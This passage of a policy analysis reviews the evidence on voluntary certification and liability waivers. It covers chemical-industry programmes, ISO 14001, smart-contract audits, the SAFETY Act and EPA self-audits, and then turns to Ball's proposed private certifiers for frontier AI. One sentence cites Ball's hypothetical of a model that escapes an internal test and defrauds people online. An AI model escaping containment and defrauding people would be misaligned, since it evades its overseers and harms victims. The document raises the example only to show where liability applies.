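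Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. To check whether unmeasured differences between companies explained this, King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, and membership grew only from 130 companies to 160. The safest reading is that they found no sign of a benefit. Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported substantial progress.

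Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate selection from improvement more rigorously in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution occurs plant by plant. If political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more willing to join, for example, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme tests the effect of membership more fairly.

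After correcting for who joined and for other differences between plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members of Responsible Care did no better than non-members at cutting toxicity-weighted air pollution. In several versions of the test, membership raised this pollution by 7 to 9%, about as much as the average plant cut in a year. In the uncorrected figures, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The study also found signs that the companies that joined had more difficulty reducing pollution.

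The programme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a similar method on 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) and found that membership improved members' accident records. Accidents are far more visible than gradual chemical releases, and one company's accident can hurt the others. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its programme. The programme therefore partly protected members' reputations whether or not they polluted less.

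### The ISO 14001 environmental standard

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, sets out how a facility should manage its environmental affairs. A facility has to review its practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems, but it does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. Companies may declare their own compliance, but the organization strongly encourages outside certification, with a new audit each year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

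Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured quality by the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that a facility spent out of compliance with those rules. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. A facility that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for one that had always or never complied.

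This resembles a scheme that reaches marginal developers. A facility that always complies may already have a good reputation, while one that never complies may find the standard too expensive. But the differences are small in absolute terms, and Potoski and Prakash offer these motives only as possibilities.

To separate selection from improvement, they first estimated how likely each facility was to join, based on factors such as its size, past compliance and number of government inspections. They then compared later compliance, adjusting for unmeasured factors that might affect both joining and compliance. They concluded that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year. The reduction was somewhat smaller among facilities with perfect records, which had less room to improve.

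That estimate relies heavily on the adjustments. On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The method also assumes that a facility's emissions affect its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. But a plant with high emissions might attract more scrutiny.

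Potoski and Prakash's second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), gives the result some support. It examined more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) notes that other researchers are less optimistic about these systems.

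### Audits, sanctions and public disclosure

| Scheme | Who checked members | Who joined | Improvement after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly the sites themselves | Untrustworthy sites at twice the rate of others | Not measured |
| BBBOnLine | The certifier's own evaluators | Possibly safer sites | Not measured |
| Responsible Care, early years | The members themselves | Dirtier, larger and better-known companies | None found for pollution |
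| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, every year | Facilities with middling records | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |

The most obvious difference between these schemes is outside auditing. In interviews, regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits stopped ISO 14001 members from shirking. Audits may also help companies that break rules out of ignorance by forcing managers to look for the causes of violations.

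This explanation did not hold up well after Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared how accidents changed at members and non-members, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. But serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect, and members may already have made the easier safety improvements.

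King and Lenox argue that sanctions matter too. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a scholar of self-regulation whose work King and Lenox draw on, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". ISO 14001 has almost no sanctions, which is why Potoski and Prakash call it a weak sword. But the facilities they studied also faced government inspections and fines under clean-air law, and those inspected more often were more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if the mandatory rules were weaker.

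Public disclosure probably helps outsiders judge a certificate only if it lets customers or regulators compare companies directly. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, which works only while outsiders cannot measure what members do. Yet chemical companies' emissions were public throughout the period they studied, and dirty companies still joined and lagged behind. Raw emissions figures are hard to compare until someone adjusts them for toxicity, plant size and type of product, which took King and Lenox considerable work.

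Poor performers joined both Responsible Care and ISO 14001, so a difference in applicants alone does not explain why one looked better than the other. A scheme that rewards members through reputation can benefit from attracting poor performers, because they have the most room to improve, and attracting them is a failure only if they do not improve after joining.

### Software vendors that promise to pay

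Some security software vendors have volunteered for more liability by offering cyber warranties, which are promises to pay a customer if the vendor's product fails to stop an attack. Woods (2023) identified 14 such warranties in *Lemons and Liability*. WhiteHat Security announced the first in 2014, offering a refund and up to $250,000 of the costs of a breach. By 2023, some vendors were promising up to $5 million.

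In theory, warranties should attract good vendors because they cost bad vendors more. Woods tested this with 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of ratings, because only five products had warranties and one or two popular vendors could account for much of the difference. Woods also acknowledges that ratings reflect things like customer service, and that buyers struggle to judge how well a product stops attacks even after installing it. He did not follow products over time, so he cannot say whether offering a warranty led any vendor to improve.

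The promises are also narrow. AsTech, which audits software, offered a warranty that covered only losses from vulnerabilities publicly known at the time of the audit. The backup company Rubrik covered ransom payments to unlock encrypted files but not payments to stop criminals from leaking them. Since 2018, CrowdStrike has offered a warranty of up to $1 million for data breaches, but it would not cover the company's faulty update of 2024. Companies that can write the terms of their own liability will probably accept it for the failures they are best at preventing.

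Few vendors followed these examples. Even in the market for protecting individual devices, where warranties were most common, products with one received less than a quarter of the ratings. Woods found no warranties for software outside the security industry. He concludes that voluntary warranties alone will not shift responsibility to vendors on a large scale.

### Audits of smart contracts

The closest software parallel to a voluntary safety audit is the smart contract audit in cryptocurrency. A smart contract is a program that carries out transactions automatically on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Developers combine smart contracts into lending or trading services known as protocols. A flaw can let a thief take users' money, and the transaction usually can't be reversed. The law generally doesn't require an audit, but many developers pay for one before launch to reassure users.

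*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023; working paper revised October 2025) covers 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch. Audits were more common among riskier designs, such as protocols that relied on outside data or ran on several blockchains. They were also more common among protocols that held more user money, had raised outside funding or had more social media followers. These developers had more to protect and a bigger audience to impress, so their decision to get an audit does not suggest that they were careless.

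Landsman and colleagues measured quality by whether a protocol was hacked within six months of launch, which happened to about 4%. In a simple comparison, audited protocols were more likely to be hacked than unaudited ones. The researchers attribute this to selection, since riskier protocols buy more audits and attract more attacks. When they matched audited protocols with similar unaudited ones, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

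They also studied what happened after August 2022, when the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. This advice encouraged audits for reasons unrelated to any particular protocol's safety. Afterwards, the share of protocols with audits rose about 11 percentage points more among those whose users vote on how to run them than among others. These additional audits did not measurably reduce hacks or losses, so the results do not support the idea that simply having an audit makes code safer. However, with only about 200 hacked protocols in the sample, the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

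The choice of auditor may matter more. Landsman and colleagues found fewer hacks and smaller losses among protocols that used one of the leading audit firms, but only with some methods. When they applied one standard correction for selection, they found no significant difference between leading and lesser firms. They did find a difference in a test based on the release of ChatGPT, which made it easier for developers with public code to check their own work and reduced their demand for expensive auditors. That test assumes ChatGPT did not affect hacks in any other way, but attackers could have used it to study the same public code, which would have made those protocols less safe whoever had audited them.

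"Bug bounties", which pay independent researchers for each flaw they find, were also associated with fewer hacks and smaller losses. Bounty hunters are paid only when they find a flaw and keep looking while the product is in use, whereas an ordinary auditor receives a fixed fee and usually examines the code once, before launch. Only 4% of protocols had a bounty programme before launch, though many more adopted one afterwards, often in response to a hack.

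Auditors also lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share, roughly a fifth of a leading firm's average, in the three months after a hack of a protocol they had audited. Landsman and colleagues could no longer detect the loss after six months. Protocols that had used lesser-known auditors often moved to leading ones after a hack, so customers learned from failures, but mainly from their own. Investors also seem to reward audits of uncertain value. In earlier research that Landsman and colleagues review, protocols' token prices rose when developers announced an audit.

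### Reputation and immunity as rewards

These records are good evidence that a lax certifier attracts bad applicants even when the only reward is a better image, and that participation numbers are a poor measure of safety. TRUSTe had far more members than BBBOnLine, and nearly half of the smart-contract protocols bought audits that, on average, had no measurable benefit. An AI certification scheme that relied on what developers said about themselves would probably have similar problems, whatever it offered in return.

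The records of programs without immunity are less useful for predicting who would join to get it. Reputation matters most to well-known companies with large audiences, and these companies joined Responsible Care and bought smart-contract audits more often than others did. A liability waiver matters most to companies that expect the largest claims. A famous developer with a dangerous model would want both a certification seal and a waiver, but a little-known developer with an equally dangerous model might ignore the seal and be eager for the waiver.

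If customers learn that a seal means little, companies have less reason to pay for it, although TRUSTe's history suggests that this can take many years. A liability waiver, however, would remain just as useful to a developer after the public stopped trusting the certificate, until a legislature or regulator changed the rules.

A certifier's mistakes can do more harm when a certificate limits liability. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet, a company that offered free gifts, and cleared it. The New York Attorney General later sued and found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. TRUSTe's approval had misled people, but it did not take away anyone's right to sue. If the approval had also waived liability, the same mistake could have left the users without compensation. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence in their worst misjudgements,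 which would give them a reason to be careful that TRUSTe lacked.

Cyber warranties may attract better vendors because those vendors expect to pay out less often. A safe harbour rewards vendors in the opposite way, by removing liability, so Woods's result does not suggest that the same vendors would be the first to seek one.

The two rewards partly overlap. King and Lenox note that a chemical company could cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it had not been negligent, so some members may have joined partly for legal cover. Potoski and Prakash come closest to measuring the effect of formal protection. About half of US states protected companies from some legal consequences of violations found in their own audits if the companies promptly disclosed and corrected them. Facilities in those states were no more likely to adopt ISO 14001. However, the federal Environmental Protection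 Agency opposed such protection, so companies may have doubted that it would hold. The protection also covered only what an audit found, which is much less than a waiver of liability for later harm.

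## What existing immunity laws have done

Several American laws already give companies legal protection in return for good practice, and the one that offers the least protection provides the best evidence about the proposed bargain. The histories of all these laws are better evidence than those of reputation-only schemes, because the laws offer the same kind of reward as the bargain.

### State cybersecurity safe harbours

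Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the closest legal parallel to the bargain proposed for software. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that contains administrative, technical and physical safeguards for personal information and reasonably conforms to an industry-recognised framework. In return, the Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives the company an affirmative defence against tort claims (claims for wrongful harm, such as negligence) alleging that its poor security led to a data breach. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

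Under Ohio's law, the company assesses its own programme without an auditor, and a court examines it only if someone sues after a breach. The Ohio State Bar Association warns that the company must have been following its written programme at the time of the breach, not just keeping it on file. It adds that the law does not specify how a company can prove that its programme conforms to a framework.

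A company that could prove it followed a recognised framework might have won a negligence case anyway, since doing so is good evidence of reasonable care. The defence is most useful if it makes the result more predictable by giving judges and juries a published framework to compare the company's conduct with. Vague rules about proof reduce that benefit.

Texas offers much less protection. The statute published by the Texas Legislature (2025) applies to businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information. If such a business had a qualifying cybersecurity programme at the time of a breach, the people harmed can recover their actual losses but not exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) lists NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 27001,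 an international security standard, as examples of what may qualify.

The bill's sponsor, in a statement on the Texas Legislature's website, argued that small firms are especially vulnerable to attack because they lack money and technical expertise. They also face a real threat of lawsuits. Workplace Privacy Report describes a rise in class actions over data breaches, including some against small businesses after breaches that affected relatively few people. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, concludes in *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* that the law does little to change the risk small businesses face. The firm also criticises the law for not defining businesses "in" Texas, which could mean companies incorporated there or any company that sells there.

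A narrow waiver may achieve little, as an invented example shows. A Texas firm expects $40,000 a year in breach claims, and a qualifying programme would halve that. Without the law, the programme is worth buying if it costs less than $20,000 a year. The law raises this limit to $21,000, because the firm also avoids exemplary damages, which make up 5% of the remaining $20,000 in claims. The law therefore changes the firm's decision only if the programme costs between $20,000 and $21,000. A defence against all the claims, if courts accepted it half the time, would raise the limit to $30,000.

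It is hard to tell whether companies responded to either law. Companies do not apply for protection, so neither state has a list of participants, and a company that is never sued may never mention the law. Comparing breach counts in Ohio and other states would not settle the question, because better security also helps companies notice more breaches. A lawsuit is evidence of how well the defence works only if the company raises it and the case reaches a ruling instead of settling. Texas's law has also been in effect only since September 2025. To learn from a safe harbour for AI developers, a legislature would need to make them register when they joined.

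### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 requires companies to apply, so its record is much fuller. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies were reluctant to develop and sell security technology for civilian use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews each application and can approve equipment, software, security guards or a stadium's whole security programme, according to *Luncheon With Special Guests From DHS* (Jones, Parker and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides that includes a presentation by the office that administers the Act.

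The approval criteria in U.S. Congress' *Safety Act Legislation* (2002) include evidence that the technology works or that the government has already used it, evidence that it is ready for immediate deployment, and an "extraordinarily large or extraordinarily unquantifiable" risk of third-party claims. DHS also considers whether the seller would keep the technology off the market without protection, which is close to Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for immunity.

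The standard form of approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. It also bars punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court. Victims bear any loss above the cap unless someone else compensates them. But unlike a simple waiver, the insurance requirement ensures that money is available up to the cap.

A higher level, certification, adds the government contractor defence. FindLaw's *The SAFETY Act of 2002* explains that, to defeat this defence, a claimant must essentially prove that the manufacturer lied to DHS when it applied. A lower level covers promising technology that is still being tested, but it lasts about three years and comes with limits on use. According to DHS's list of benefits, protection at every level applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

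Designation normally lasts five years and can be renewed. But according to DHS's *Designations*, technology deployed during that period stays protected for as long as it remains in use, even if the seller's designation lapses. That may suit a fence, which changes little after installation, but it would suit an AI model less well, because users can find dangerous new uses for a model long after its release.

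Applying is fairly cheap. DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application for designation takes 80 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $8,000, and notes that a large portion of applicants are small businesses or other small organisations. DHS aims to decide within 120 days, including 50 for technical and economic review. Since the cost deters few companies, the review has to keep out weak products, and it may be doing so. DHS expects about 130 applications for designation a year, while UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, a repost of the department's review of 2025, reports 75 approved technologies. The two figures may not count the same things, but they are consistent with a considerable share of applicants failing or withdrawing.

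Take-up has been steady for nearly two decades. DHS approved 67 products and services in 2007 and 65 in 2008, bringing the total to 240, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). By May 2025 the total had passed 1,400. If DHS counted approvals the same way throughout, that is an average of about 70 a year since 2008.

The kinds of applicant have changed more. Government Executive (2006) counted about 70 products, and the largest groups were sensors for biological and chemical agents, surveillance and intrusion detectors, and weapons screening at airports. Only six were software or other IT equipment. The approvals from the second half of 2026 include an X-ray scanner for vehicles, a high-security fence and emergency management software, but also crowd-control staff, a Manhattan office tower and the security programmes of two stadiums. Most host stadiums for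 the 2026 football World Cup had active protection.

These companies kept applying although nobody had tested the protection in court. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, described a dispute in 2018 as the Act's first test in 15 years. Other benefits probably explain much of the demand. Jones and colleagues list lower insurance premiums, higher coverage and a stronger reputation alongside the liability cap, and report that some customers require approval before they buy. Companies also advertise their approval. Many applicants may care less about the waiver than about S in the earlier model, the business they would lose without a certificate.

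The evidence that the Act makes companies more careful is anecdotal. Venable (2018), a law firm drawing on its experience with applications, reports that companies have to formalise their processes, tighten hiring requirements, add training and introduce quality control to prove that their services work. Jones and colleagues credit the programme with higher security standards at sports arenas nationwide. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from people with an interest in promoting the programme, and neither compares applicants with similar companies that stayed out. Since a product must already be effective to win a designation, some participants are also likely to receive protection for work they would have done anyway.

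### The dispute over the Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on an outdoor concert, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert ground. Claims Journal (2018) reported that stadiums and office buildings had gained SAFETY Act protection by then, but hotels had not. It cited an expert who thought the constant flow of people might make it harder for casino resorts to qualify. But the guards at the concert worked for Contemporary Services Corporation, which had both designation and certification under the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) noted that the firm displayed its designation prominently on its website.

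In July 2018 MGM Resorts sued hundreds of victims, asking federal courts to declare that it was not liable to them. It based its complaint on the approval its security contractor had received under the SAFETY Act, which protects customers as well as sellers. DHS's *SAFETY Act for Liability Protection Fact Sheet* explains that victims may not bring similar claims against the buyers or "downstream users" of an approved technology. The Nevada Independent reported that MGM considered itself a downstream user because it had helped arrange for the contractor to guard the concert.

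One obstacle to MGM's argument was that DHS had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, asked whether the department would agree with MGM. MGM's lawyers argued that the Secretary of Homeland Security could reach no other conclusion, and that the law did not give the Secretary sole authority to decide. Venable counted eight different judges facing the question, so their answers might have differed.

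The other obstacle was how far a contractor's protection extends. Finch thought MGM was interpreting the Act far too broadly. The approved firm had guarded the concert, but the gunman fired from the hotel, so a victim who blamed the hotel's own security would not be complaining about the approved service. If MGM had won on both points, victims might have been able to sue only the guard firm, which had capped liability and, through its certification, the contractor defence.

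The Act had some effect. MGM cited it to move victims' lawsuits from state courts to federal court, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, published by MGM's own lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson. In September 2020 a judge approved an $800 million settlement with more than 4,400 victims and relatives (Ritter, 2020, *Judge approves $800 million Las Vegas shooting settlement*). MGM paid $49 million, its insurers paid $751 million, and MGM admitted no liability. The settlement set no precedent, so it gave other companies no guidance on who may declare an act of terrorism or how far a contractor's protection extends.

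The worked examples assumed that only a developer that passed the audit would gain protection, but in this dispute a company that had not been reviewed tried to rely on its supplier's approval. Many businesses build products on frontier models they did not train. If a certificate also protected them, a careless business could gain a waiver without any examination of what it had built. If it did not, a claimant could still sue the business, which might then try to recover the money from the developer. A statute would need to settle both points in advance.

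### Environmental self-audits

Environmental law deals with a different obstacle. A company often has to audit itself to learn whether it complies with pollution rules, but the audit creates evidence that others can use against it. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). In the early 1990s, some companies that found and reported violations received large fines, which gave other companies reason to audit less, or less thoroughly.

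The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for violations that companies find and report themselves. An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. The policy removes the whole punitive part if the company:

- found the violation through systematic auditing
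- reported it within 21 days, before anyone else prompted it to
- corrected it within 60 days
- took steps to prevent it from happening again and cooperated with the EPA

A company that meets the other conditions but finds the violation without systematic auditing gets a 75% reduction in the punitive fine. If a company saved $200,000 by delaying new equipment and faced a punitive fine of $300,000, it would pay $200,000 if it found the violation through systematic auditing, $275,000 if it found it another way, and $500,000 if an inspector found it first.

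The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm. It is also an unenforceable guideline for officials, so a company has little basis for a court challenge if the EPA refuses to reduce a penalty. The policy does not stop injured neighbours from suing.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented these numbers as proof of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations reported in 137 cases under the policy with violations that the EPA found by ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of those the EPA found. Fines for the self-reported violations were also lower before any reduction. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify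 authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Companies seem to have volunteered their least serious problems, but the evidence may overstate this for two reasons. Three very large cases, including GTE's, supplied 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through legally required monitoring, which probably rules out many emissions violations. Some companies may therefore have been willing to report worse violations that did not qualify. Even so, the number of participants was a poor measure of how much pollution the policy prevented.

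### Whether companies that disclosed became more careful

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested whether companies that reported violations went on to behave better. It compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with thousands that had not. Each disclosing facility was matched with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The study then tracked accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report such releases.

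After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer accidental releases than matched facilities, or 0.35 fewer a year in a sample that had averaged 1.7. The improvement came from facilities with no recent violations, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by only 7% at facilities with recent violations, a drop that could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

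Inspections fell by 23% at disclosing facilities with clean records but did not measurably fall at other disclosing facilities. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) also found that the EPA reduced its scrutiny of participants. Facilities with clean records could not have counted on fewer inspections, because the policy never promised them and some EPA staff told Toffel and Short that they regarded disclosure as a sign of other hidden problems.

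Accidental releases are a better measure here than violations, because inspectors who visit less often will also find fewer violations. An early version of the study, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2007), relied on compliance records and was more open to this problem. However, companies report their own releases, and a facility that expects fewer inspections may report them less carefully. Matching facilities on past records also cannot rule out that those that disclosed had managers who were already planning to improve. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), again found that both compliance and environmental performance improved.

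Inspection pressure seems to have influenced who disclosed. In related research that Toffel and Short summarise, facilities were more likely to report violations if inspectors had recently visited, if the EPA had taken enforcement action against them, or if a special programme had targeted them for scrutiny. The EPA used this pressure deliberately, telling small steel mills that they had a chance to comply before it and the states "begin increased inspections". Not every study has found that inspections increase disclosure, but Toffel and Short conclude that companies mostly come forward when they fear getting caught, and that regulators have to spend heavily on enforcement to make self-policing work.

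Many states went further than the EPA. By August 2001, 20 states had laws granting both privilege and immunity for self-audits, five granted only privilege and one granted only immunity, according to a list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce. Privilege keeps audit documents out of court, while immunity removes penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them. Toffel and Short compared each facility with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between facilities, such as location, so they could not tell from their results whether facilities in these states behaved better or worse.

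Privilege could hurt an injured person's case more than a reduced fine would. Someone suing over pollution can test the air or water independently, but someone suing over an AI model would depend largely on the developer's records. A privilege for safety audits could hide evidence that the developer knew about a danger. It would probably make developers more candid with auditors, but it would also make carelessness harder to prove later.

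### Who applied, and what they had to fear

| | State cybersecurity laws | SAFETY Act | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A court, after a breach and a lawsuit | DHS, before approval | The EPA, after the company reports |
| Protection | Ohio: a defence to tort claims. Texas: no exemplary damages | Liability cap, sometimes a near-complete defence | Reduced fines for violations already corrected |
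| Who took part | No register of participants | Security firms, many of them small, and later stadiums | Companies with mostly minor violations |
| Effect on care | Hard to measure without a register | Anecdotes of better procedures | About 20% fewer accidental releases, mainly at facilities with clean records |
| Threat beforehand | Real and growing lawsuits | Very large but rare claims | Regular inspections and fines |

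The EPA's policy has the best evidence of improvement, but it forgives only part of the penalty for past violations that a company has already corrected, while the proposed bargain would waive future liability. Under the EPA's policy, the next violation can still bring a full fine and any victims can still sue. Companies therefore still have a reason to be careful, and the policy creates little of the moral hazard that a waiver of future liability would. Toffel and Short's results support rewarding a developer for reporting and fixing dangerous flaws, but not excusing it from harm that its model causes later.

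Their results also complicate the earlier distinction between careful and marginal developers. The facilities with clean records improved, so they were not merely windfall participants, and a good record evidently does not mean that a company has nothing left to fix. The facilities with poor records had more to fix but improved little, if at all, despite reporting violations. Toffel and Short suggest admitting only companies with good records to such programmes, as some US agencies already do. That would keep out many of the companies most likely to misuse protection, but it would also give up on improving them.

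The threat of legal action influenced participation less consistently than the models predict. Companies disclosed pollution violations when inspectors were near, as expected. But security firms applied for SAFETY Act protection year after year even though no court had tested it, at least partly because customers and insurers valued the approval. If buyers of frontier AI came to insist on a similar approval, developers might volunteer for audits even without any liability protection.

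## What AI proposals would waive

American lawmakers and researchers have proposed several versions of the bargain for AI developers that would waive different claims. One would excuse a developer when a customer misuses its model, another when a doctor or lawyer relies on a wrong answer from it, and a third only when the damage is catastrophic. Some require the developer to pass an audit, while others only require it to publish documents. A federal bill would instead make checks compulsory and give developers no protection.

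### Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the audit version in most detail. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Later bills call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Each IVO would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that opted in would choose an IVO, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would not be liable in tort if someone else misused its model and caused harm.

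The waiver would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover claims under statutes, such as consumer protection or civil rights law. A developer would stay liable for its own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test inside the company and starts defrauding people online.

Certified developers would no longer be liable for ordinary negligence, however. A developer that refuses to spend $1 million on a test that would prevent $5 million in expected losses is negligent under the formula from the barge case. If a customer then exploited a flaw the test would have caught, a certified developer would owe the victims nothing unless a court found that skipping the test was gross negligence.

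The certificate would cover a whole company. Ball argues that individual models change too often, sometimes almost weekly, to be a useful unit. He also argues that legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date. Many thresholds written before developers began training models to reason at length would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

Several IVOs would compete on cost and methods. The commission would judge whether an applicant was technically capable of the certifications it planned, but would have no broad power to make rules. To keep IVOs independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell investments in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry.

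He also wants the scheme to compete with ordinary liability, so that developers can choose between the two. But each developer would compare only its own costs. It might prefer the certificate because audits prevent harm more cheaply than lawsuits do, or because the audits are easy to pass.

### Why Ball would excuse developers for misuse

Ball's main argument compares AI to electricity, railways and telephones. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, although a power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. He argues that so much human activity depends on these technologies that their suppliers could not pay for every misuse, and that the same will be true of AI.

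Liability also depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A railway can be misused in a limited number of ways, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so Ball thinks almost any harm could count as foreseeable to an AI developer. He imagines a world of ape-like humans where someone discovers spring water that gives drinkers full human intelligence and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, the business would soon fail.

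His other objections concern how American courts work:

- Claimants tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another is more to blame. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had caused harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target.
- Courts award very different sums for similar injuries, and few cases reach a trial that could set a precedent.
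- Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries.
- A developer can always protect a model better by keeping it on its own servers. Courts might therefore find developers careless simply for letting people download their models.
- One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

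The comparison with phone companies has two weaknesses. Many of the protected industries are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in the country, and they have to follow those rules, whereas an AI developer could decline to join his scheme. A phone company also has little control over what callers say, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball lists monitoring and resistance to misuse among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. A waiver for misuse would weaken the developer's financial incentive to do these tasks well, so the IVO would have to replace that lost incentive.

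Foreseeing a misuse does not by itself make a developer negligent. The claimant must still prove that the developer skipped a precaution whose benefits outweighed its burden. Ball argues more persuasively that judges and juries without technical knowledge might get this wrong. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for immunity also starts from mistakes by courts, but it requires an accurate regulator, and IVOs have no record yet that would show how accurate they are.

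The vaccine figure supports a different policy, because the vaccine programme replaces lawsuits with a fund that pays victims and Ball's waiver has no such fund. Someone harmed by a misused model could claim compensation only from the person who misused it, or perhaps from a business that had deployed it carelessly.

### A damage threshold and a shared licence

Under Ball's proposal, legislators could keep developers liable for the worst cases by limiting the waiver to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that size, the developer would get either no protection or a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care.

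A developer would owe nothing for a $499 million loss but might owe the whole of a $501 million one, not just the $1 million above the $500 million threshold, so the two sides would have a strong reason to argue over the exact amount. Ball notes that damages are difficult to estimate without the lawsuit that the waiver is supposed to prevent, and says the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate them.

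A rebuttable presumption against all tort claims could replace the waiver instead. Ball expects some developers might then decline to join. That seems likely, since the presumption may add little to the protection they already have.

The commission could revoke an IVO's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations, and all of that IVO's clients would then lose their protection. Ball designed this rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient IVO. If two developers choose a lax IVO and one of them causes a major harm, the other may lose its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a stricter one.

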